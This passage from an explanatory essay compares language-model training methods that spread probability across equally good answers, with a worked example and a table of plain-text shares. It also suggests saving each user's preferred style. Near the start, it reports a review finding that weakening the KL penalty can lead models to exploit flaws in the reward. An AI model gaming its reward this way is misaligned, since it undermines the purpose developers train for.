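Training for variety has technical drawbacks too. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken or remove the KL penalty in training on checkable problems, and notes that they often make training unstable, encourage models to exploit flaws in the reward, or lower accuracy on the first attempt. A user who reads only one answer is affected by the lower accuracy but doesn't see the variety.

Nor is there a neutral way to spread probability over tied answers. Suppose a reference model has three equally good replies about sleep: two with bullets, which it gives 60 and 30 per cent of the time, and one in plain text, which it gives 10 per cent of the time. Their rewards are equal, and among people who write such advice, 70 per cent use plain text. The ideal result of each method gives plain text a different share:

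| Method | Share of plain text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training with a KL penalty | 10% |
| Soft Preference Learning, with η twice β | 19% |
| MARA | 33% |
| Inverse probability scaling, counting each format as one outcome | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on what people write | 70% |

MARA gives each text an equal chance, so it favors bullets, which two of the three texts use. Inverse probability scaling can give each format an equal chance, but someone must first decide that format is what matters. Fine-tuning follows current human practice, and ordinary training follows the reference model. Choosing any of these rules means taking a view on what deserves an equal chance. The judges found the replies equally good, so their judgments give no reason to prefer one rule over another.

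For format and tone, a developer can often avoid choosing one style for everyone by asking each user once and saving the answer. Each user then gets a consistent style, such as plain text or bullets, even though the model's output varies across users. This works less well for jokes and metaphors, because the same person may want something different each time. It isn't suitable for safety rules, which also have to protect people other than the user.
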